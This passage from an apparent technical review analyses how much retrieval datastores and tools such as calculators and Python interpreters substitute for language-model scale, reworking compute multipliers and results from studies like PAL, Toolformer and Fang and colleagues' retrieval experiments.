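The curves leave out the computation needed to answer each question. Three passages add about 1,000 tokens to the prompt. If a question and its answer take 100 tokens, and a model with N parameters uses 2N operations per token, Pythia 1B with passages needs 2.2 × 10¹² operations per question, about the same as the 2.4 × 10¹² that Pythia 12B needs without them. But Llama 2 7B with passages needs 1.5 × 10¹³, almost six times as many as the closed-book 13B model it outperformed. At these lengths, retrieval saves computation per question only when the model using it replaces one more than 11 times larger.

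Searching the datastore also takes compute and memory. Shao and colleagues compared each question with every vector in the index. Lyu and colleagues report that the vectors take up 12.4 terabytes. That implies about 4 billion vectors and about 6 × 10¹² operations per search. Each search would take minutes unless all the vectors were in memory.

Approximate search avoids most of that computation. CompactDS needs 456 gigabytes of memory. *DS SERVE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about 200 gigabytes by leaving most of the index on disk, and a search still took about 0.2 seconds. Ning and colleagues estimated that searching one of the 12 parts of their datastore took about 7 million operations, while their smallest model used 1.7 trillion to read the passages and write an answer. With a good index, retrieval mainly requires memory, storage and the computation to process a longer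 prompt.

Whether retrieval is cheaper overall depends on how many questions people ask. In discussing MassiveDS, *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues that an advantage in training compute supports a claim about total cost only when combined with assumptions about storage, searching, longer prompts and workload.

### Text that the closed-book model never had

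The multiplier of 12 also does not separate the benefit of having more text from the benefit of keeping text outside the weights. Pythia 1B could retrieve from 100 billion tokens on top of its training text, and Pythia 12B could not. Some of those 100 billion tokens were probably absent from both models' training data.

A fairer comparison would use a Pythia 12B that had also trained on those 100 billion tokens. The extra training would take 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 200 times as much compute as indexing them. It might not help much with rare facts, since models need to see a fact many times to store it well, but Shao and colleagues didn't test this. Holding a model fixed and enlarging its datastore measures how much that model gains from access to the text. This is what a developer with a finished model needs to know, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned by training on the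 same text.

The problem also affects newer models. Much of MassiveDS comes from RedPajama, a collection assembled for pretraining, so a recent model may have trained on many of the passages it retrieves. To separate the effect of repeating training data from the effect of adding new information, researchers have to control both what a model trains on and what it retrieves, as Singh and colleagues and *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) do.

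## Training on a corpus and then retrieving from it

In two studies, retrieval helped language models, and most of the gain came from text they had already seen in training. This implies that training had not extracted everything useful from that text. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, used models of up to 78 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues, whose scaling law adds a term for the datastore, used much smaller models and also varied the datastore's size.

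### Five models and their own training text

Fang and colleagues, working mainly at Apple, trained five ordinary language models at about 20 tokens per parameter. The text came from 13 public collections with about 1.2 trillion tokens between them, mostly web pages, with some scientific papers, forum posts, Wikipedia articles and mathematics. The same collections then served as the datastore. A retriever with 0.6 billion parameters searched them for each test question, and a second network of the same size reranked the best 100 documents. The results on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams, were as follows:

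| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Closed-book | With retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 6.4B | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 12.6B | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 23.3B | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 36.8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 77.8B | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The smaller models had trained on only part of the 1.2 trillion tokens, so the full datastore included text they had not seen. To control for this, Fang and colleagues limited the datastore to the same amount of each collection as the model had trained on, and MMLU scores stayed much the same. For the smallest model, they also tried a datastore of the exact text it had trained on. Its score rose from 48.7% to 58.6%, compared with 60.6% for the full datastore, so retrieving text it had already seen provided 83% of the full datastore's gain.

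### How the multiplier depends on the curve

Fang and colleagues calculated the multipliers from an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, that they fitted to the five closed-book scores:

score = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀C − 22.39))).

C is the training compute. The curve rises from 0.25, the score from guessing among four options, towards 0.9407, the assumed highest achievable score. It is halfway up when log₁₀C is 22.39, which makes C about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, and 0.7968 sets how steeply it rises.

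For the model with 36.8 billion parameters, which scored 77.75% with retrieval before rounding, the calculation goes like this:

1. Subtract the guessing score: 0.7775 − 0.25 = 0.5275.
2. Divide 0.6907 by that number, which gives 1.309. The exponential term must therefore equal 0.309.
3. The natural logarithm of 0.309 is about −1.173. Dividing by −0.7968 gives 1.47, so log₁₀C is 22.39 + 1.47, or about 23.87. That is 7.35 × 10²³ FLOP.
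4. Divide by the 1.74 × 10²³ FLOP that the model actually used. The multiplier is 4.2.

The largest closed-book model had almost exactly that budget, which makes this result easy to check. It scored 76.3%, about 1.4 points below the curve. The true multiplier for this row is therefore higher than 4.2, but the data don't show how much higher because no closed-book model in the study reached 77.8%.

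The curve is further off for the smaller models. It predicts 57.9% for the model with 12.6 billion parameters, which scored 60.2% without retrieval, so part of that model's multiplier of 7.2 does not come from retrieval.

A simpler curve fits the same five scores better. If each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the errors, the predictions are never off by more than 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the sigmoid. On this curve, the multipliers from the smallest model to the largest are 4.5, 6.8, 5.4, 5.7 and 5.0, with no clear trend. (The simpler curve ignores the ceiling on scores, so it can't hold indefinitely.)

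Fang and colleagues summarize the benefit as a multiplier of about 5, which both curves support. They also conclude that retrieval becomes less effective with scale, because their multiplier falls from 7.2 to 2.9. That conclusion is weaker, since the fall depends largely on the choice of curve. The 2.9 figure is also extrapolated to a closed-book model with nearly three times the compute of any they trained.

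In the raw scores, the benefit of retrieval either shrinks with model size or stays constant, depending on how it is measured. The gain fell steadily from 11.9 percentage points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest, but retrieval removed 23% of the errors at all five sizes.

The multipliers also exclude the compute used to build the index. Embedding 1.2 trillion tokens with a 0.6-billion-parameter retriever takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute but 0.2% of the largest model's. Including it lowers the smallest model's multiplier from 5.3 to 4.2.

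Two of the models can be compared directly, without a curve. With retrieval, the 6.4-billion-parameter model scored 60.6%, slightly more than the 12.6-billion-parameter closed-book model, which had used 3.4 times as much compute.

### Which questions improved

Retrieval helped more in science, technology and mathematics than in the humanities, although it might be expected to help most with subjects that require a lot of memorized facts. The average multiplier was 6.2 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. For the largest model, retrieval raised scores by 6.5 points in the first group and 3.0 in the second. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is harder for models to learn in training, and that the extra text in the prompt may also let the model do more processing.

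Subjects don't divide neatly into recall and reasoning. For the smallest model, the subjects that gained the most included medical genetics (21.1 points), world religions (18.5), philosophy (17.9) and high-school physics (16.9). High-school physics gained only 5.7 points when the datastore was no larger than the model's training text, so new text mattered more in that subject than it did overall.

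Retrieval and a larger model also helped with similar kinds of questions. Fang and colleagues took the questions that the smallest model got wrong and compared those that only retrieval corrected with those that only the 12.6-billion-parameter model corrected. Professional law and professional psychology were the most common subjects in both groups. This fits the extension reading, on which retrieval has much the same effect as additional scale.

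Leaked questions don't explain the results on MMLU. About 14% of MMLU questions appeared in the training collections, as did 32% of Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Fang and colleagues removed every retrieved document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 tokens with a Math-500 problem. The MMLU scores hardly changed. The Math-500 scores fell more, but retrieval still clearly improved them. Reworded questions could have passed this filter, but the closed-book models had also trained on the same collections, including the leaked questions.

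### Adding test-time compute

Fang and colleagues then used the datastore with Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta. They added self-consistency, a form of test-time compute that has the model answer a question several times and uses the most common answer. In the most elaborate version, they also varied the retrieved documents between attempts. SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts, chosen because models tended to get them wrong.

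| Method | MMLU | Math-500 | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 71.6% | 48.7% | 30.6% | 1.5% |
| Voting only | 75.3% | 55.9% | 31.4% | not tested |
| Retrieval and reranking | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% | 74.0% |
| Retrieval, reranking and voting on varied documents | 82.1% | 64.4% | 36.8% | not tested |

The jump from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA came from retrieval and reranking alone. On the other tests, retrieval and voting each helped, and combining them helped more. On MMLU, the sigmoid curve implies that the full method was equivalent to training with 11 times the compute, but voting without retrieval was already equivalent to 2.1 times. These multipliers are rougher than the earlier ones because Llama 3.1 8B had trained on far more tokens per parameter than the models used to fit the curve. Its training data probably overlaps heavily with the datastore, but the extent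 is unknown because Meta hasn't published that data.

The SimpleQA results also depended on how Fang and colleagues had turned web pages into text, since careless extraction removes facts that training and retrieval could have used. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4% with a widely used copy of Wikipedia and 69.0% with a newer copy that kept more of the tables, lists and information boxes.

### A scaling law with a datastore in it

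Singh and colleagues trained models in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, following the design of the open model OLMo 2. They used up to 100 billion tokens of web text for training and datastores of up to 20 billion tokens. In the latest version of their paper, the scaling law is

L(N, D, R) = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀ − K·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·r).

The first three terms are those Hoffmann and colleagues used, applied here to how badly the model predicts the correct answer to a question. The last term is the gain from retrieval. In it, n stands for the size of the model, s for the number of training tokens per parameter, and r for the size of the datastore, while K scales the gain.

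The exponent δ (delta) sets how quickly the gain shrinks as the model grows, and ζ (zeta) how quickly it shrinks as the model trains on more tokens per parameter. If either exponent is negative, the gain grows instead. The values differ widely between tests:

| Test | δ | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.47 | 0.16 |
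| CommonsenseQA | −0.43 | −0.25 |

On Natural Questions, a model ten times larger, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, gains only a quarter as much from retrieval. A model of the same size trained on ten times as much text gains 55% as much.

The remaining constant, η (eta), sets how large the datastore has to be before it starts to help. When Singh and colleagues fitted the law for each test, η always rose to the highest value they allowed. With η that large, each doubling of the datastore increases the gain by about the same amount across the whole range they tried, so the law contains no point at which retrieval stops helping.

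Letting the gain depend on the model slightly improved the predictions on all nine tests. The average error on results held out from the fit was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% with the same gain for every model.

Singh and colleagues also compared retrieval from the model's training text with retrieval from text it had never seen. For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving from the training text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from new text. New text had the largest advantage for models that had trained only briefly, and almost none for those that had trained on many tokens per parameter. The 72% to 92% range agrees well with the 83% for Fang and colleagues' smallest model, even though the two groups used different tests and retrievers.

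### What a datastore token is worth

A developer with a fixed amount of text has to decide how much of it to train on and how much to put in a datastore. Singh and colleagues used the law's first three terms to work out how many training tokens a model would need to reach the same loss without retrieval as it did with retrieval. They subtracted the number of tokens the model had trained on and divided the difference by the number of tokens in the datastore. The result is the number of training tokens that each datastore token replaces.

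A datastore token began to replace more than one training token at about five training tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). A token helps more as training text below that ratio and more in the datastore above it. On Natural Questions, each datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens for models trained on one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred.

The numbers rise because further training lowers the loss very slowly once a model has trained on a lot of text, so even a small reduction from retrieval matches the effect of many more training tokens. The rise doesn't mean that retrieval helps well-trained models more. The reduction in loss per billion datastore tokens became smaller as the models grew and had mostly levelled off by 3 billion parameters.

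Token counts also leave out the compute used per token. Singh and colleagues used a retriever with 8 billion parameters, so embedding a token took 16 billion operations, while training their 1-billion-parameter model took only 6 billion per token. For that model, each datastore token would have to replace 2.7 training tokens to keep total compute the same. A smaller retriever would lower that number. In the MassiveDS experiments, embedding a token took only 0.35 billion operations.

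### Does the gain shrink as models grow?

The main studies of how retrieval scales seem to disagree about the effect of model size:

| Study | Models | Datastore | Retriever | Measure | Gain as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO | 150M to 7B | up to 1.75T tokens | BERT, with weights frozen | text prediction | constant, at about 15% |
| Fang and colleagues | 6.4B to 77.8B | 1.2T tokens | 0.6B, with a reranker | MMLU accuracy | falls in points, constant as a share of errors |
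| Singh and colleagues | 30M to 3B | up to 20B tokens | 8B | prediction of the correct answer | falls on most tests |
| Singh and colleagues | 30M to 3B | up to 20B tokens | 8B | multiple-choice accuracy | rises |

Part of the disagreement is about what "constant" means. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* describes RETRO's gain as constant with model scale. The gain was constant as a percentage, but the absolute reduction in bits per byte on web pages fell from 0.16 for the smallest model to 0.12 for the largest. Similarly, the gain in Fang and colleagues' results shrank in points but stayed at 23% of errors. RETRO also benefited from near-copies of the test text in its datastore, which a small model can copy about as well as a large one.

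Singh and colleagues' two results are harder to reconcile, since they come from the same models. Their explanation is that accuracy also depends on how probable the model finds the wrong answers. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and a retrieved passage discusses both Canberra and Sydney. A small model may then predict "Canberra" with a much higher probability than before, but still get the question wrong if "Sydney" also becomes more probable and stays ahead. A larger model is better at using the passage to tell the two apart. When Singh and colleagues used a measure that compares the probabilities of the answer choices, the larger models gained more on most of the tests, as they did in accuracy.

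The two studies still conflict on accuracy itself, which improved more for larger models in Singh and colleagues' study and less for larger models in Fang and colleagues'. Singh and colleagues' largest model used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the compute used for Fang and colleagues' smallest. The most likely explanation is that the gain in accuracy first rises and then falls as model size increases. Very small models can't make good use of a passage on a multiple-choice exam, as Pythia's near-chance scores with MassiveDS also suggest. Very large models already know many of the answers, so they have fewer errors to correct. No study has yet covered the whole range with one retriever and one datastore.

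### Does a larger datastore stop helping?

Singh and colleagues found that their models typically already had 91% of the largest gain observed with one datastore token per parameter. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, saw no obvious levelling off as MassiveDS grew to 1.4 trillion tokens.

The two results are compatible if a small datastore brings a large gain and each later doubling adds a little more, as in Singh and colleagues' law. Their datastores went up to about 20 tokens per parameter, so the last 9% of the gain took as many as four doublings. Even the smallest sample of MassiveDS, at 14 billion tokens, came to two tokens per parameter for Llama 2 7B. Shao and colleagues were therefore measuring the slow rise after the early jump, and they plotted it on a logarithmic scale, where equal gains from each doubling form a straight line.

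The datastores also differed in content. Singh and colleagues used only general web text, while larger samples of MassiveDS also held more of the Wikipedia articles that answer many of the questions. Unlike Shao and colleagues, Singh and colleagues saved memory by heavily compressing their vectors and searching only part of the index for each question, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a larger datastore.

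One token per parameter isn't a general rule, either. The law fitted the results equally well whether it used the datastore's absolute size or its size relative to the model. Whether the datastore contains the right pages probably matters more. Fang and colleagues found that adding large amounts of web text to Wikipedia changed SimpleQA scores only slightly, because Wikipedia already held most of the answers. When the answers are spread across the web, a larger collection can help more than a larger model, as Ning and colleagues found.

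### Inefficient training as an explanation

A model may gain from retrieving text it has already trained on because it had too few parameters to store the content, or because training failed to put the content into the weights in a usable form. Fang and colleagues favor the second explanation and conclude that current pretraining doesn't make full use of its data. If they are right, better training methods would reduce the multiplier without more parameters.

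The strongest evidence for this comes from an experiment that kept both the model and the documents fixed. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, started with Llama 3.1 8B and the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. In active reading, a model first proposes ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or quizzing itself. It then writes new text by following each suggestion, and that text becomes training data. The scores on the 3,449 questions were:

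| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Training on the pages repeatedly | 15.9% |
| Training on paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Training on generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Training on active reading | 66.3% |
| No further training, with the right page in the prompt | 65.9% |

The same 8 billion parameters could therefore hold four times as many of these facts as the model had learned from ordinary repetition. The generated questions and answers covered the facts at least as well as active reading did, so Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the text.

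The tie with the last row makes training look better than it is, because an untuned 8B model is poor at answering from text in its prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, tuned to follow instructions, got 90.6% with the right page in its prompt. On a set of questions about companies' financial filings, many requiring reasoning, the 8B model got 26.8% with active reading, compared with 44.4% when the right document was in its prompt.

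Active reading also became harder with more documents. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia pages, recall of the original facts fell substantially. They restored it by making larger changes to the weights at each training step and mixing in more ordinary text. They then trained an 8B model, WikiExpert, on material generated from all of Wikipedia. Its score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of Llama 3.1 405B. On Natural Questions it improved only from 29.0% to 31.2%, below the 405B model's 41.5%.

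WikiExpert was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Embedding Wikipedia with Fang and colleagues' retriever takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.0% on SimpleQA with that index. Even with a much better training method, storing obscure facts in the weights took almost 15,000 times as much compute as embedding Wikipedia for retrieval, and reached about a third of the score.

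Other experiments confirm that ordinary training does not extract all the useful information in a corpus. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text and had it rewrite that text as tutorials, tables and lists of questions. They then trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of the original and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the second model predicted new text better than the best model trained on the original alone, although the rewrites added no outside information. *AFCS* (2026) describes a method that picks out individual facts and then generates text about each one. Its largest gains on PopQA were on facts of low and medium popularity, where retrieval also tends to help most.

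Text missing from the training corpus is a separate problem, which neither more parameters nor better training can fix. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes a small model with web search that answered factual questions much better than a larger one without it. When the developers checked whether the most useful pages had been available in training, they found only 35% in the final training text. Filters had removed another 24%, and the remaining 41% had never been collected. A search engine's advantage over closed-book models therefore comes partly from covering more text. Experiments that retrieve from the training corpus exclude this part of the advantage.

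The developers also tested the training method on a fixed set of encyclopedia pages. Adding rewrites and generated questions raised the score by 6.9 points compared with repeating the pages. But longer training runs did not produce the expected gains until the developers had generated such material for a much larger share of their factual web pages. They concluded that each fact had become too rare in the training data as the amount of other text grew.

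Retrieval may also have an advantage that better training can't easily match. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that models can use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they have only learned it in training, because a model reasoning over a prompt can use the information in ways that didn't matter when it was learned. For example, a model that has learned which club hosted a band's first concert may be unable to name the band when given the club. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble answering such reversed questions but were no worse at recognizing the right answer in a list, so the models had stored the facts but had trouble recalling them in that direction. They also found that larger models stored more facts but did not necessarily recall a larger share of them.

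These findings count against one version of the limit reading, that models run out of room. At the sizes tested, the same parameters could hold many more facts than ordinary training put there. But how meaningful the compute multiplier is depends on the closed-book model used for comparison, and Fang and colleagues trained theirs in the ordinary way. Lin and colleagues didn't add a retriever to WikiExpert, so neither study measured how much retrieval still adds once a model has been trained thoroughly on its corpus.

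## Calculators and code interpreters, with the tool on and off

A model can produce the right method for a calculation and still get the wrong answer, because it drops a digit or runs out of room to write the steps. With a calculator or code interpreter, the model specifies the steps and the tool carries them out. The tool is easy to switch off, so researchers can give one model the same problems with and without it.

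### A calculator for school problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. OpenAI's models often made arithmetic mistakes, so Cobbe and colleagues annotated the worked solutions in the training set by repeating calculations inside double angle brackets, as in `<<4*2=8>>`. Models trained on these solutions learned to write the annotations themselves, and when they did so during testing, a calculator filled in the result instead of the model.

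The problems were still hard for models with a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters and extrapolated their scores to larger sizes. By this estimate, which they called naive, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Since the calculator was already doing the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors must have been in choosing the steps.

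Using more compute at test time was a more efficient way to improve accuracy than making the model larger. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem and trained another model, a verifier, to pick the best one, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Writing out the steps also helped a 6-billion-parameter model, which solved 20.6% of the problems with written steps and 5.2% without them.

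### Programs in place of written steps

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave more of the work to the tool. They showed a model a few examples of problems solved with short Python programs, then gave it a new problem. For instance, if Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes a program that sets `money_initial` to 23, `bagels` to 5 and `bagel_cost` to 3, multiplies the last two and subtracts the product from the first. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 8, so the model never calculates the answer itself.

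Most of their tests used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on both text and code. They also built GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K in which a random integer of up to seven digits replaces one number in each question. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Model and method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, answering at once | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| PaLM, 540B, reasoning in text | 56.9 | not tested |
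| Codex, reasoning in text | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Codex, writing programs | 72.0 | 61.2 |

Gao and colleagues emphasized that Codex with an interpreter beat PaLM by 15 points on GSM8K. More than half of that lead came from using Codex, which also beat PaLM when both reasoned in text. The interpreter added 6.4 points. That gain shrank to 2.4 points (80.4% against 78.0%) when Codex answered each question 40 times and the most common answer counted, so repetition in plain text fixes many of the same errors.

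The gain on GSM-Hard is much larger because the arithmetic is harder. About half the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues compared 25 of the written solutions with solutions to the original questions, and in 16 the reasoning was almost identical, so the model had usually chosen the right steps and then failed to carry them out. PAL's score fell by 11 points, which can't be due to bad arithmetic, so larger numbers must also have led to some wrong programs or made some questions odd.

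An interpreter can do more than a calculator because a program can keep track of quantities and lists as well as do arithmetic. In earlier experiments that Gao and colleagues cite, a calculator raised GSM8K scores by only 2.3 points for Codex and 1.7 for PaLM. Another task involves counting objects of a certain kind, such as the vegetables in a list that also includes furniture. Codex still had to decide which objects were vegetables, but using an interpreter raised its score from 73.0% to 96.7%.

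Gao and colleagues also asked Codex to write the program and then state its result without running it. The score on GSM8K fell to 23.2%. The drop exaggerates the value of the interpreter, because the programs contain no intermediate results, so the model had to produce the final number at once. It is fairer to compare the interpreter with reasoning in text, where the model calculates along the way.

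By 2022 the estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters already looked far too high. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters and extra training on mathematical text, scored 78.5% on GSM8K without a tool by voting over 40 answers. Voting makes the test easier than giving a single answer, as Cobbe and colleagues had in mind, but Minerva had about 18,000 times fewer parameters than their estimate.

### Toolformer's self-made training data

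PAL's examples told the model to write a program for every problem. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn for itself when to call a tool. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. People wrote only a handful of examples for each tool. The model made the rest of its training data:

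1. Given a few examples, GPT-J goes through ordinary web text and proposes tool calls. In a sentence saying that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, it might propose dividing 400 by 1,400 just before "29%".
2. A program runs each call and records the result, here 0.29.
3. The system measures how well GPT-J predicts the next few tokens when it has the call and its result. It compares this with the better of two alternatives, having no call at all and having the call without the result.
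4. If the result lowers the loss by more than a set amount, the call stays in the text. Otherwise the system deletes it.
5. GPT-J trains on the text with the surviving calls.

Schick and colleagues tested the finished model on three sets of school mathematics problems, with tool calls allowed and then blocked. Scores are percentages:

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
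| Toolformer, calls blocked | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer, calls allowed | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer used the calculator on almost every problem and scored more than twice as high as GPT-3, a model 25 times its size. But the test handicapped GPT-3, which saw no examples and got credit only if the first number it wrote was correct. In the PAL experiments, Codex solved 74.0% of ASDiv and 69.9% of SVAMP with a few examples in its prompt, without using a tool or writing out any steps. Codex was a newer model, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but Toolformer's lead is weak evidence of how large a closed-book model has to be to solve such problems.

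Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment with four smaller models, of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Below about 775 million parameters, tools made almost no difference, except for the Wikipedia search, which may have been easier to use. Above that size, the models became better both at solving problems unaided and at using tools, and the gap between performance with and without tools stayed large.

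The threshold probably depends on training as well as model size. Toolformer's method produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. Two years later, *T1* reported that a 360-million-parameter model benefited from checking answers with code after learning to do so from a larger model's examples.

### Stronger baselines

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) suspected that weak baselines had made tools look better than they were. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, they ran 342 few-shot experiments, in which the model learned to use the tool only from examples in its prompt. They tested four models, including GPT-3 and a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The tool was a calculator for the two test sets that involved arithmetic and Google Search for the two that required looking up facts.

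The study compared five ways of using tools with several baselines without tools. In one baseline, the model saw the same examples of tool use but had to write the tool's output itself.

On average, the tools did not improve performance. A method without tools performed best in ten of the 16 combinations of model and test set. On GSM8K, however, a method with a calculator did best for three of the four models. Tools also made the prompts 5 to 10 times longer and the generated text 2 to 5 times longer.

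With most methods, the models called the tools in more than 90% of cases. Jacovi and colleagues examined a sample of errors and found that about 80% of those on arithmetic tasks came from giving the calculator the wrong input, and the rest from misusing a correct result.

These findings conflict with PAL less than they seem to. A calculator helps little on GSM8K because the arithmetic is so easy, and the earlier experiments with Codex and PaLM also found little benefit. Jacovi and colleagues saw no greater benefit on the questions with the largest numbers but, unlike PAL, they didn't rewrite questions to include seven-digit numbers or test a code interpreter.

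Jacovi (2024) wrote in a later summary for Google, *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, that training models to use tools looked more promising than showing them examples. Developers have since done this training on a large scale, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times with access to the tool, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. The model thus practices sending the tool the right input, the step where most of the few-shot errors arose.

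### A proof with a random oracle

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to explain why models trained this way do better. Other researchers had argued that reinforcement learning in plain text only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. Lin and Xu set out to prove that a tool removes this limit.

They define a model's empirical support as the set of responses that it produces with at least some small probability, ε (epsilon). The proof compares the same language model with and without a tool:

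1. Anything the text model can write, the model with the tool can also write, by never calling the tool. Adding a tool therefore takes nothing away.
2. Now suppose that a solution depends on the output of a random oracle. This is an imaginary device that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input.
3. The model with the tool calls the oracle and copies the string into its solution.
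4. The text model has to guess, and its chance of guessing right is 2^(−m). Its probability of writing the complete solution is therefore 2^(−m) times that of the model with the tool.
5. For large m, one can choose an ε between the two probabilities. The solution is then in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text model.

With 256 bits, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and a larger model would do no better.

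The proof is valid, but it has little to do with calculation. No rule connects the oracle's inputs with its outputs, so the string is missing information, like the current weather in Paris. Python doesn't contain a random oracle either. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealized version of functions such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random. But SHA-256 follows a published procedure, and a model that knows the procedure could in principle work through it in text instead of guessing. The important question is then how many tokens the work takes.

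### A loop over ten million numbers

Lin and Xu also argue that a program can be much shorter than the same work written out in text. Suppose that solving a problem means checking every number from 1 to 10 million. In Python this takes a loop of two or three lines, or a few dozen tokens, and the program doesn't get longer if the limit is 10 billion. A model working in text has to write out every check. At an optimistic ten tokens per check, that comes to 100 million tokens, about 6,000 times the 16,384-token limit in their experiments.

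They call a strategy feasible if the model can carry it out within its token budget. They prove that for any budget, some problem is large enough that the text model can't complete the strategy while the model with Python can. The same holds for solving large systems of equations or searching a network, where the written version also grows with the size of the problem.

The theorem's result depends mainly on the fixed budget. If the budget doubles, the text model can handle a loop twice as long, so the theorem doesn't identify any particular problem that text models can never solve. It also compares strategies rather than answers. A model that has to count the multiples of 7 up to 10 million doesn't need to check each number, because one division gives 1,428,571. Lin and Xu would count that as a different strategy. Much of mathematics consists of finding such shortcuts, and a more capable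 model should find more of them.

When a calculation has no shortcut, writing it out in text takes far more compute than running it as code. At 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to write 100 million tokens. Ordinary code could make 10 million simple checks with something like a billion operations, so the text version takes about a billion times as many. Adding parameters widens the gap by increasing the operations per token, unless the larger model can fit many checks into one token. The limit reading's phrase "absurd cost" is accurate for long calculations of this kind, though it applies to test-time compute and not to storage in the weights.

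### Qwen3-8B with and without Python

Lin and Xu trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to solve the problems with a Python interpreter and the other to solve them in text. They tested both on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition, and on 512 of the hardest problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

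They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With k = 256, it is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Text, k = 1 | Python, k = 1 | Text, k = 256 | Python, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
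| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

On the Omni-MATH problems, the text model needed 256 attempts to do about as well as the model with Python did in eight. The model with Python solved 79 problems (15.4% of the total) that the text model never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on nine (1.8%) that the text model did solve. In the proof, adding a tool can't reduce what a model can solve, but a model trained with a tool may use it when another approach would work better, or may fail by chance.

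Lin and Xu tested whether the gain arose because many of the problems need heavy calculation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 to 5 for how far a standard algorithm would solve it. The gain was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but Python still added about 9 points at k = 256 on the least algorithmic ones, rated 2.5 or below.

The model's solutions suggest how running code helps. One problem was to count the pairs of m and n, each up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another can fit inside a certain circle. The model used geometry to reduce the question to an equation, then wrote a program to test whether the equation has a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and got 940. On an abstract problem about the roots of polynomials, it guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, used Python to calculate the roots in several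 other cases, and then looked for an algebraic argument.

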